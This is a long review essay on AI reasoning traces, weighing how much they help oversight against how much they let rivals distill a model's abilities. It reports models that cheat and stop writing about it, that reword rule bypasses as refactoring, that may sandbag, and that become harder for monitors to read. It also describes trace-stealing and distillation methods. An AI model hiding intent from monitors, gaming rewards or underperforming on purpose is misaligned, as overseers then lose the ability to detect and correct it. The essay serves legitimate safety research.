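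This probably explains how a weaker programmer could supervise a stronger one. Baker and colleagues write that traces can contain signs of misconduct "more legible than the behavior itself". Emmons and colleagues give the example of a model that wants full control of a user's computer and writes that it will lie to get it. An overseer can recognise that as misconduct without knowing what the model would do with the computer.

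If intent usually takes this form, an internal monitor could read the whole trace and pass only a few non-technical sentences to a human reviewer. Developers could then oversee the model's conduct while exposing very little know-how. But none of these experiments tested how little of the trace a reviewer needs to see. Baker and colleagues gave their monitors the full trace, and a reviewer who received only the flagged sentences would have to trust the monitor to pick the right ones.

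Other kinds of misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, take more expertise to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, explains that an overseer who sees only the actions would struggle to tell deliberate failure from lack of ability. The overseer may be able to tell from the trace if the model writes that it is holding back. Otherwise, the overseer has to judge whether a competent model would have made the same mistake, which takes knowledge of the research.

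The wording of the trace also matters. In tests with impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more likely to write that it was bypassing the rule. An overseer with little programming knowledge can object to a plan to bypass a rule, but to object to a reorganisation she has to understand the code well enough to see what it achieves. OpenAI doesn't take the milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but whatever the cause, the overseer has to rely more on the technical content.

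### Traces that inform overseers less

A trace can fail an overseer because the evidence isn't in it or because she can't make the evidence out. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) treats these as separate problems. It measures what the trace contains by the quantity

$$I(Z; O \mid X),$$

which is how much the trace $Z$ reveals about the model's output $O$ to someone who already knows the prompt $X$. If this is zero, the trace adds nothing to what the prompt reveals, even for a perfect monitor. If it is large, a monitor of limited ability may still miss most of it.

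Some reasoning traces are hard to read. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' traces were notably easier to read. Harder questions produced less legible traces. The garbled passages also seem to contribute to the answers. When Jose cut the traces off where they became too hard to read and let the models continue to an answer, accuracy fell by 53 per cent. Deleting the garbled passages might therefore leave the overseer with a readable trace that no longer accounts for the answer.

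This problem also arises outside the laboratory. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would not have understood the originals.

A readable trace may also fail to reflect the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish several ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need to write to have room to compute, even though the words don't correspond to the computation. Or it may conceal its reasoning in the wording. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing, where researchers had hoped traces would at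 least be reliable.

Training can make a model's reasoning traces less useful to overseers. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for traces in which a monitor detected cheating, it behaved better at first. With more of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They therefore advise developers not to train the trace heavily, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result. Like Korbak and colleagues, they warn that showing traces to users could push developers towards such training.

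The clearest sign of declining monitorability came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Another model acted as the monitor and saw only the reasoning trace, only the actions, or everything. OpenAI scored the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it correctly cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when they saw only the trace, generally lower when they saw everything, and higher when they saw only the actions. Averaged across the tests, monitors with the trace still did substantially better than monitors without it.

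Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter, left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap disappeared. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which weakens one of the two reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for expecting traces to reveal misconduct.

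Some tests showed a gap even between traces of equal length. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Astra did acknowledge the patient's influence in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an overseer could learn more from Astra's answers than from Sol's, but less from its traces.

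OpenAI released the model anyway. It cites tests in which Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, and it expects monitoring of actions to catch highly destructive conduct even without a reasoning trace. But it warns that further declines of this size would soon make its current systems much less able to detect many kinds of misconduct.

Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements so that outsiders can follow the trend. The causes remain uncertain. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the possible causes, which also include accidental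 grading of the reasoning trace and new designs that let models reason without text.

For a developer deciding whether to release traces, the decline means that each trace is less useful for oversight, but the capability it gives away may not fall by as much. An empty trace is of little use to anyone, but one that leaves out the patient's influence and still sets out a full medical argument could teach a reader as much medicine as before, while giving the overseer less information about why the model answered as it did.

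## Experiments that train weaker models on reasoning and on summaries

A model has to train on another model's arguments to learn medicine from them. Researchers have run many experiments with this kind of training, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

### How a student learns from a teacher's text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the usual form of distillation, the student sees a question and the teacher's text up to some point, and training raises the probability it gives to the token the teacher wrote next. Training reduces a quantity called the loss,

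$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the teacher's tokens and $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore works hardest on the places where the teacher did something the student didn't expect.

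Suppose the question is how to factor 8051. If the teacher's text is just "83 × 97", the student can lower its loss by memorising those digits, which won't help it factor 9991. If the text works through the difference of squares instead, training also pushes the student to write those steps. The procedure stays the same across thousands of examples while the numbers change, so the student learns to predict the procedure. It then writes out the steps when given a new number, and each step makes the next one easier to get right.

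Outsiders see only the tokens a teacher chose, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that training on text sampled from the teacher adjusts the student, on average, in the same way as training on the teacher's full probabilities. The text gives a noisier signal, but outsiders can reduce the noise by training on more of it.

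### From short rationales to DeepSeek-R1

Distillation is older than reasoning models, and at first students learned mainly from a teacher's answers. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model write a short rationale for each answer, and trained students to produce both. Their loss has two parts,

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}},$$

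where the first term covers the answer, the second covers the rationale, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale counts. A marker in the prompt tells the student which of the two to write, so after training it can answer without writing a rationale at all. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, a student with 770 million parameters beat PaLM itself, although PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt. The rationales had evidently changed how the student answered, since it no longer wrote them.

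A model can also learn from its own rationales. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model attempt questions, kept the rationales that led to correct answers, trained the model on them and repeated the process. On common-sense questions it reached 72.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.0 per cent for the same model trained on answers alone. The model learned without a stronger teacher, so a developer who hides every reasoning trace can't fully prevent others from getting good reasoning to train on.

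In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much weaker models could gain from training on a stronger model's full reasoning traces. It used its reasoning model R1 to generate about 800,000 training examples, most of them long worked solutions that included false starts and corrections. As the newsletter The Sequence recounts, DeepSeek filtered these for correctness and readability, then trained ordinary open models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters to predict the text, with no reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported scores of 28.9 per cent for the smallest model, 55.5 per cent for one with 7 billion parameters and 72.6 per cent for one with 32 billion. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent. GPT-4o, which is far larger than most of these models but was not trained to reason at length, scored 9.3 per cent.

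DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter model, which reached only 47.0 per cent on the same competition. It concluded that small models do better by learning from a strong model than by practising alone. Later evidence is more mixed. Javaheri and colleagues compared two models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base on three sets of mathematics problems. The model that another team had trained with a newer form of reinforcement learning averaged 93.6 per cent, while DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 91.4 per cent.

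Developers have since started using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores every token (Lu, 2025, *On-Policy Distillation*). This corrects mistakes the student actually makes, which would never appear in a good teacher's text. But the scoring usually requires the teacher's token probabilities, so showing traces to overseers wouldn't by itself let a rival train this way.

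*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter teacher that receives both the question and the solution, so it only has to write an explanation connecting them. The teacher is rewarded for how well a student understands the solution after reading the explanation. Students trained on its explanations did better on competition and graduate-level problems than students trained on the processed traces of much larger models. An explanation written after the fact can therefore teach at least as well as a record of how a model found the answer. The translators of Kim and Lee also work from a finished solution, which they rewrite for a small checker, so replacing the trace with their explanation may not make the text less useful to a student. But a translator is trained to write text that can be checked, not to teach, so its explanations might affect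 students differently.

### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Anyone copying a model's abilities would probably continue training after distillation, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 through several rounds of distillation and reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested what each kind of training contributes. The student models trained on the same mathematics questions in each case, and most learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, and two harder test sets, Minerva Math and MATH500.

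| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

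Reinforcement learning beat distillation for all five students, and combining the two beat either alone. Distilling first added more than six points over reinforcement learning alone for the Llama and Gemma students, but only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen students. Qwen models are poorly suited to this research, because other researchers have found that they can improve even when the rewards are meaningless.

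The benefit of combining the two shows up in a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model gets a question right at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, pass@$k$ shows which problems a model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 1 per cent and its pass@128 is 72 per cent.

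On a hypothetical test of two problems, student A solves the easier one 80 per cent of the time and never solves the harder one. Student B solves the easier one 50 per cent of the time and the harder one 5 per cent of the time. A has the higher accuracy, 40 per cent against 27.5, but its pass@128 can't exceed 50 per cent, while B's is above 99. Reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce when A tries the harder problem. B sometimes solves that problem, and training can make those successes more frequent.

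In the experiments, distillation tended to produce students like B. It raised pass@k at high $k$ more than reinforcement learning did, but raised accuracy less. This is because the distillation loss heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student learns to spread its probability over everything the teacher might do, including approaches it will often get wrong. Reinforcement learning narrows the student's output towards whatever already works. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* concludes that a developer testing a defence should look at what the student can solve over many attempts, because this indicates how much later training could improve it.

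Results on a different task are consistent with this. In *OPDSearch+* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine, first by on-policy distillation and then by reinforcement learning. It outperformed earlier models of that size trained by reinforcement learning alone, with gains of 13.1 and 8.5 per cent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

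Most distillation experiments stop before reinforcement learning starts, so they may underestimate how much a text helps the student model. A student that performs poorly after training on the text may still succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

### What a shortened trace teaches

Developers who replace the reasoning trace with a summary assume that the summary leaves out much of what a student model would learn from the trace. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested shortened traces, though they wanted to make training cheaper rather than to stop copying. Two open teacher models, with 397 billion and 120 billion parameters, each solved about 283,000 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Other models then shortened the traces to an average of between 9 and 21 per cent of their original length, keeping the essential steps.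 Students with 0.8 billion to 20 billion parameters trained on either the original or the shortened traces.

The original traces won in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. The lead over the better of the two shortened versions ranged from 2.2 to 8.3 points. For one 9-billion-parameter student the full comparison came out as follows:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
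| Final answers only | 78.1% |
| Traces shortened by one model | 81.5% |
| Traces shortened by another | 83.0% |
| Original traces | 86.2% |

Training on the full reasoning raised this student's score about eight points above training on answers alone, and the better shortened version kept about five of those points. For most students, the shortened traces also matched or beat original traces that the researchers had cut off at the same length, so a good rewrite can teach a student more per word than truncation does.

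Students trained on original traces wrote between 3 and 19 times as much before answering, so some of their lead may come from this extra working rather than from better ideas. Reinforcement learning might also have narrowed the gaps, but Griot and colleagues did none.

### Two results that seem to clash

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued that exact reasoning traces need protection for cybersecurity. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, and the advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning. O'Shei gives the direction of the result but no scores or model sizes, so readers can't tell from this account how much hiding the traces would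 hinder a copier. The size of the effect matters all the more because the finding supports a policy that OpenAI has commercial reasons to want.

Javaheri and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion a couple of months earlier. They suspected that researchers were judging defences too early, before reinforcement learning gave the student a chance to recover, and they tested both summaries and traces altered to spoil training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was again the teacher, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model was the student. A 7-billion-parameter model summarised the teacher's solutions, a weak 3-billion-parameter model expanded each summary into full working, and the student trained on the expanded text.

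After distillation, the student trained on rebuilt text scored 10.3 per cent on Minerva Math and 10.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 13.7 and 12.4 per cent for the student trained on full traces. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap.

| Text used for distillation | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
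| Text rebuilt from summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, after a second round | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt text, after a second round | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

All these scores come after reinforcement learning. The second round repeated both kinds of training on harder questions.

In the first round, the summaries helped about as much as the traces on the two harder tests. The student with rebuilt text led by eight of the 500 problems on MATH500, which could easily be chance. On the grade-school problems, it finished twelve points behind, and scored below even the student that had no distillation. Javaheri and colleagues mainly compare the harder tests, because a copier would want abilities the student lacks, and they suspect that the training questions covered too little of the easy material. The second round erased the loss on easy problems but opened a gap of about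 two or three points on the hard ones. "Essentially no gap" therefore fairly describes the results on the harder tests after the first round, but is a little generous for the whole experiment.

The researchers repeated the test with commercial models. They obtained the full reasoning traces of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a weakness they disclosed to the developers. They then trained the same Llama student either on these traces or on text rebuilt from the summaries the companies show users. The two kinds of student scored similarly on hard problems. The researchers had only the summaries for Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, but the student still improved.

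In a further comparison, the weak model wrote out solutions without seeing any summaries, and its text was useless as preparation for reinforcement learning. The gain must therefore have come from information in the summaries.

### What could explain the difference

OpenAI's students trained on the summaries themselves, as O'Shei describes it, while the Llama student trained on text rebuilt from summaries. Javaheri and colleagues also trained the student directly on summaries. It improved at first, but after reinforcement learning it did no better than a student with no distillation. In the closest comparison available, both teams found that training on exact traces worked better than training on plain summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

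Adding plain summaries to the training text can make a model perform worse. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, and its score on MATH500 fell to 19.8 per cent. Training on the answers alone gave 68.4 per cent. One of the summaries they print mostly lists what the model will do, such as set up a proportion and then solve the equations, and contains no algebra. A student model that learns to write like this states the steps without carrying them out, so it has no intermediate results on which to base its answer.

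Zhang and colleagues' method, trace inversion, trains a model to fill in the missing reasoning. One version of their paper reports that the method raised the Qwen student's MATH500 score from 56.8 to 77.6 per cent. Such gains depend heavily on the starting point. In the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, the student reached 76.0 per cent, but it had scored 71.2 per cent before this training, apparently because its makers had prepared it well for this kind of test. Training on DeepSeek-R1 traces alone brought the student to 72.2 per cent, and those traces also helped to train the model that filled in the reasoning. Some of the student's ability may therefore have come from R1 rather than from GPT-5.4 mini.

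A cleaner test copies R1, because its real traces are public. Zhang and colleagues compared training on these traces with training on traces that a much weaker model had helped to reconstruct. On JEEBench, a set of harder problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, the Qwen student rose from 28.3 per cent to 36.3 per cent with the reconstructions and to 43.7 per cent with the real traces. The reconstructions produced about half the improvement that the real traces did. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict the Oxford result, but it suggests that on harder material a real trace contains something that a reconstruction misses.

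The subject matter may account for more of the difference. A strong model doesn't need much reasoning to solve the kind of mathematics problems the Llama student practised on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces on them had a median length of only 175 tokens, about a paragraph, so a summary has little to omit. Javaheri and colleagues print one problem about the number of orders in which someone can eat seven pieces of fruit. Claude's summary names the formula, puts in the numbers and gives the result, 210. A weak model, or anyone who knows some combinatorics, could expand this into a full solution.

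Missing steps are harder to fill in for security work than for mathematics. A one-sentence summary of the GhostScript flaw would leave out the searches the model ran, the candidates it rejected and how it built a file that reached the faulty code. A weak model can fill in missing algebra because it has seen a great deal of it, but to fill in a missing step of an exploit, it would have to know what the student is supposed to learn. This would explain OpenAI's result even if its students had trained on expanded summaries. However, Javaheri and colleagues expect their method to work for long coding tasks too, although they tested it only on mathematics.

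The size of the student also matters. The Oxford team could run reinforcement learning only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and a student that small may be unable to use what a full trace adds. The team's results are some evidence of this. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the full traces of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.2 and 18.6 per cent on MATH500, while the student of the much weaker Qwen teacher scored 19.4. If a student can't benefit from a better teacher, its scores probably won't show the difference between a trace and a good summary either. In the experiments with shortened traces, the advantage of the original traces was smallest for one of the smallest students, but it didn't grow steadily with size. A student with 8 billion parameters lost more from the shortening than one with 9 billion.

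The summary result also rests on a single student model. The Qwen models scored the same after reinforcement learning whether they had first trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or nothing. The Gemma and Falcon models the team tried performed too poorly for the comparison to mean much.

The last possible explanation is the amount of later training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light, and reinforcement learning closed the gap in the Oxford experiment, so a longer run might have closed OpenAI's too. The gap that reopened in the second round is some evidence against this. Neither experiment changed one of these factors while holding the rest constant. The difference between plain and expanded summaries is the best supported explanation, since the Oxford team tested it directly. The others are plausible and may all be true.

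### Agents, whose actions also teach

An agent's actions are visible even when its reasoning isn't. A coding agent opens files, runs tests and edits lines, and whoever uses it will normally want a record of this. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) studied how much a student model with 4 billion parameters can learn from such a record, using AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks that an agent carries out in simulated apps.

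The student model completed 7 per cent of the tasks before this training. Training on the actions of a 27-billion-parameter teacher, without its reasoning, raised that to 18 per cent, and adding short summaries of the reasoning raised it to 35 per cent. When the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, training on its visible outputs and the summaries that OpenAI provides raised the student's score to 48 per cent. The student's score on a test that requires repairing real software also rose, from 3 to 28 per cent.

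Here short summaries helped without anyone expanding them first, unlike in the mathematics experiments, possibly because the actions already show the intermediate steps. For example, the summary only has to include why the agent opened a certain file, since what it did next is already in the student model's training data. For the same reason, a company that hid both traces and summaries would still give away part of the ability, because it can't hide the actions from customers who need them.

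Javaheri and colleagues make a similar point about proofs. A researcher who asks a model for a proof needs all its steps, and so does someone training a student to prove theorems. Leaving steps out harms both. This is the second premise of the argument for a conflict, in the version that applies to models. The experiments support it for an overseer who has to check an answer step by step, but less for one who is looking for misconduct, because a sentence that reveals intent contains almost no steps for a student to learn or for another model to expand.

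The amount of training text also matters. The Llama student trained on solutions to roughly 8,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of examples taken from GPT-5.4 mini. The Qwen student scored 67.0 per cent on MATH500 after training on 5,000 examples, which was below its score without training, and 80.8 per cent after training on 15,000. A few thousand solutions would have done little for this student, but a stronger one needs fewer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. That model could already do a good deal of mathematics, and a thousand examples were enough to get it to reason at length.

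## Experiments that compare how readable reasoning is with how much it teaches

The distillation experiments measured how much students learned from a text, and the oversight experiments measured how well weaker checkers could use one. Because they used different texts, they can't settle whether reasoning that a weaker reader can check also makes a weaker reader or model more capable. A few teams have come closer to directly comparing how easy reasoning is to check with how much it teaches.

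### Weak models as readers

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models working on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, served as readers. Each reader saw the question and the first three sentences of a trace, then continued the reasoning to an answer. It then tried again with six sentences, with nine, and so on to the end of the trace. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved, so a reader's failure couldn't be due to a wrong trace.

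First-order transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy over all these portions,

$$\text{FOTU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the share of problems the reader gets right after seeing the first $x$ per cent of the trace, and $n$ is the number of portions. Suppose a reader gets 20 per cent of problems right after a quarter of each trace, 40 per cent after half, 70 per cent after three quarters and 90 per cent after all of it. The score is then (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.55. The real measurement uses 50 portions instead of four. A trace scores well if its useful steps come early and are small enough for a weak model to build on.

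A trace that opened with the answer would also score well, so Roytburg and colleagues added a second-order measure of how evenly the readers' first successes are spread along the traces. This score falls when the answer appears at the start or only in the last line.

The models differed widely. These are six of the twelve, with their results on MATH:

| Model | Own accuracy | Average trace length (tokens) | First-order transfer utility |
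|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 93% | 2,164 | 0.60 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 81% | 4,471 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 593 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 0.35 |
| Magistral Small | 85% | 684 | 0.34 |

Across the twelve models in Roytburg and colleagues' study, accuracy had a correlation of −0.35 with transfer utility, which is weak evidence with so few models. Length was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68. The abstract says that the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest. GPT-OSS-120B fits this description, since it was the most accurate model over the three tests and came tenth for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the most accurate, and they came first and third.

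Long traces could also score higher simply because a tenth of a long trace contains more text than a tenth of a short one. When the researchers adjusted for length, the ranking of the models stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73 with the original ranking). They also found only a weak relationship between a trace's score and how early the answer appeared in it.

They then tested whether the same traces were easier to check. A weak model read each whole trace and had to answer yes or no to whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces came from problems that most of the large models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro made others from correct traces by inserting one subtle error and carrying it through to a wrong answer. A checker's performance has two measures: precision, the share of the traces it flags that are wrong, and recall, the share of the wrong traces that it flags.

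On MATH, Phi-3-Mini's precision followed transfer utility closely. The rank correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones (1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically). Adjusting for length lowered the correlation to 0.84 for inserted errors and 0.48 for natural ones. Recall also rose with transfer utility, though less steadily. Among the natural errors, Phi-3-Mini caught 81 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces and 35 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's, although the two models had not failed on exactly the same problems.

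The relationship was weaker elsewhere. When errors were inserted in the LSAT puzzles, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On GPQA, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.77 with precision, but this disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that a small model can recheck a line of algebra from the text alone but needs to already know the chemistry to recheck a claim about it.

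More worryingly, Llama, the weaker reader, missed more of the inserted errors on MATH in traces from models with high transfer utility (the correlation between transfer utility and recall was −0.75). Perhaps a very weak checker accepts a trace because it is easy to follow. All these correlations are based on eleven models, so none is precise.

In mathematics, then, traces that help a weak model finish a problem also tend to help it check one, as long as the model isn't too weak. But Roytburg and colleagues trained no students on their traces, so the help is limited to the problem each trace addresses. Their results support the second premise only if "do more" means getting further with that problem.

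### People as readers

Human readers had a low opinion of long traces in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). The study used questions about which facts were true at the same time. For example, given a list of Morus Hasratyan's jobs, the task is to find who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University. He was at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

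The researchers trained four student models, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 3,800 such questions. The answers were always correct, but the reasoning before them came in four kinds: DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the fact, and short traces made by a program from a template that names the relation in time and quotes the relevant fact. R1's traces produced the most accurate student for every model except Qwen3 8B. The template traces did worse than the other three kinds.

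The team also recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of reasoning. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. The median ratings included these:

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Template traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
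| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

So the text that people found easiest to follow was the worst training material, and the text they found hardest was usually the best. If this held generally, the second premise would be false for human overseers, because they could have clear explanations that students learn little from.

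But the ratings measure how clear a text felt, and nobody tested whether these readers could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only 25 people rated each kind of reasoning. A careful reader can answer the questions in a minute without help, so a long trace is mostly a nuisance, whereas someone checking a difficult proof may find the extra steps useful. Template traces also exist only for tasks where researchers already know the procedure, which rules out tasks like finding a flaw in GhostScript.

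### Students trained on wrong reasoning

The same team also trained students on deliberately wrong reasoning. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) describes template traces that name the wrong relation in time and quote an irrelevant fact, but still end with the correct answer. The team compared training on these traces with training on correct template traces and on answers alone. They used search queries with web passages (MARCO) and simple reading puzzles (bAbI) as well as the questions about time.

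| Task and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time questions, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Time questions, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Time questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

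Training on wrong traces gave the best results only on the time questions, and only for the two smaller students. Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven rows. Wrong traces usually did surprisingly little harm. When asked about Hasratyan, the small Llama model trained on wrong traces cited an irrelevant job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, then correctly named the museum. It must have got the answer from the passage and not from the reasoning it had just written.

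Bhambri and colleagues suspect that students copy the pattern of the traces and ignore their meaning. They also summarise their group's maze experiments, in which models trained from scratch kept their accuracy after the researchers swapped the traces in the training data. But in six of the seven rows above, training on answers alone did about as well as or better than training on correct traces. These tasks hardly need written steps, so it isn't surprising that the content of the steps matters little. The results may not carry over to competition mathematics, where a model that writes down a wrong intermediate result usually goes on to use it. The team limits its conclusions to questions answered from a given passage.

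The order of the steps seems to matter more than this suggests. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work in which shuffling the steps of a trace, deleting some or inserting irrelevant ones substantially hurt the performance of student models.

A student trained on incorrect reasoning traces is also hard to oversee. It answers the museum question correctly but gives a false reason, so an overseer who checked the reasoning would reject a correct answer.

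### Why models and people may disagree about long traces

The length and detail of the traces could explain much of this evidence. A long, detailed trace gives a weak model more to build on when it checks a problem and more to imitate when it trains, but it tires human readers. DeepSeek-R1's traces fit this explanation. They came third for transfer utility, trained the best students in three cases out of four, and got the worst ratings from people. The experiments with shortened traces fit too, because students always learned more from the originals.

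Transfer utility still predicted precision on inserted MATH errors after the adjustment for length, so length can't be all that matters. Students may also learn from the steps a trace spells out rather than from its false starts. They learned well from the explanations of the small teacher, which had no search to record because it received each solution in advance.

No one has properly tested this explanation. Doing so would require training students on each of the twelve models' traces and checking whether the students' gains followed transfer utility. The studies have only one model in common, R1, and they used it on different tasks.

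If the explanation is right, the conflict is worse when the overseer is a small model than when it is a person, because the small model and the student benefit from the same text. Developers don't currently train models to produce such text on purpose. Roytburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between transfer utility and the scores of reward models, which grade outputs during training. They propose making legibility to weaker models an explicit aim, which might well also make the traces better for training students.

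### Altering traces to spoil them for students

If people and students rely on different features of a text, a developer could try to remove the features that students need. The best-known attempt is antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. It changes the teacher's choice of words as the teacher writes. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the developer needs a small stand-in for the copier's student, and a copy of this stand-in that one step of training has made slightly worse at the task. Each possible next token $v$ then gets the score

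$$\log p_T(v) + \lambda\left[\log p_{S^+}(v) - \log p_S(v)\right],$$

where $p_T$, $p_S$ and $p_{S^+}$ are the probabilities that the teacher, the stand-in and the damaged copy give to the token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Tokens that the damaged copy favours become more likely, and a student that imitates them should drift towards the damaged copy.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the stand-in gives each 0.5, and the damaged copy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the first token's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.48 and the second's becomes 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.48, so the two tokens are now equally likely.

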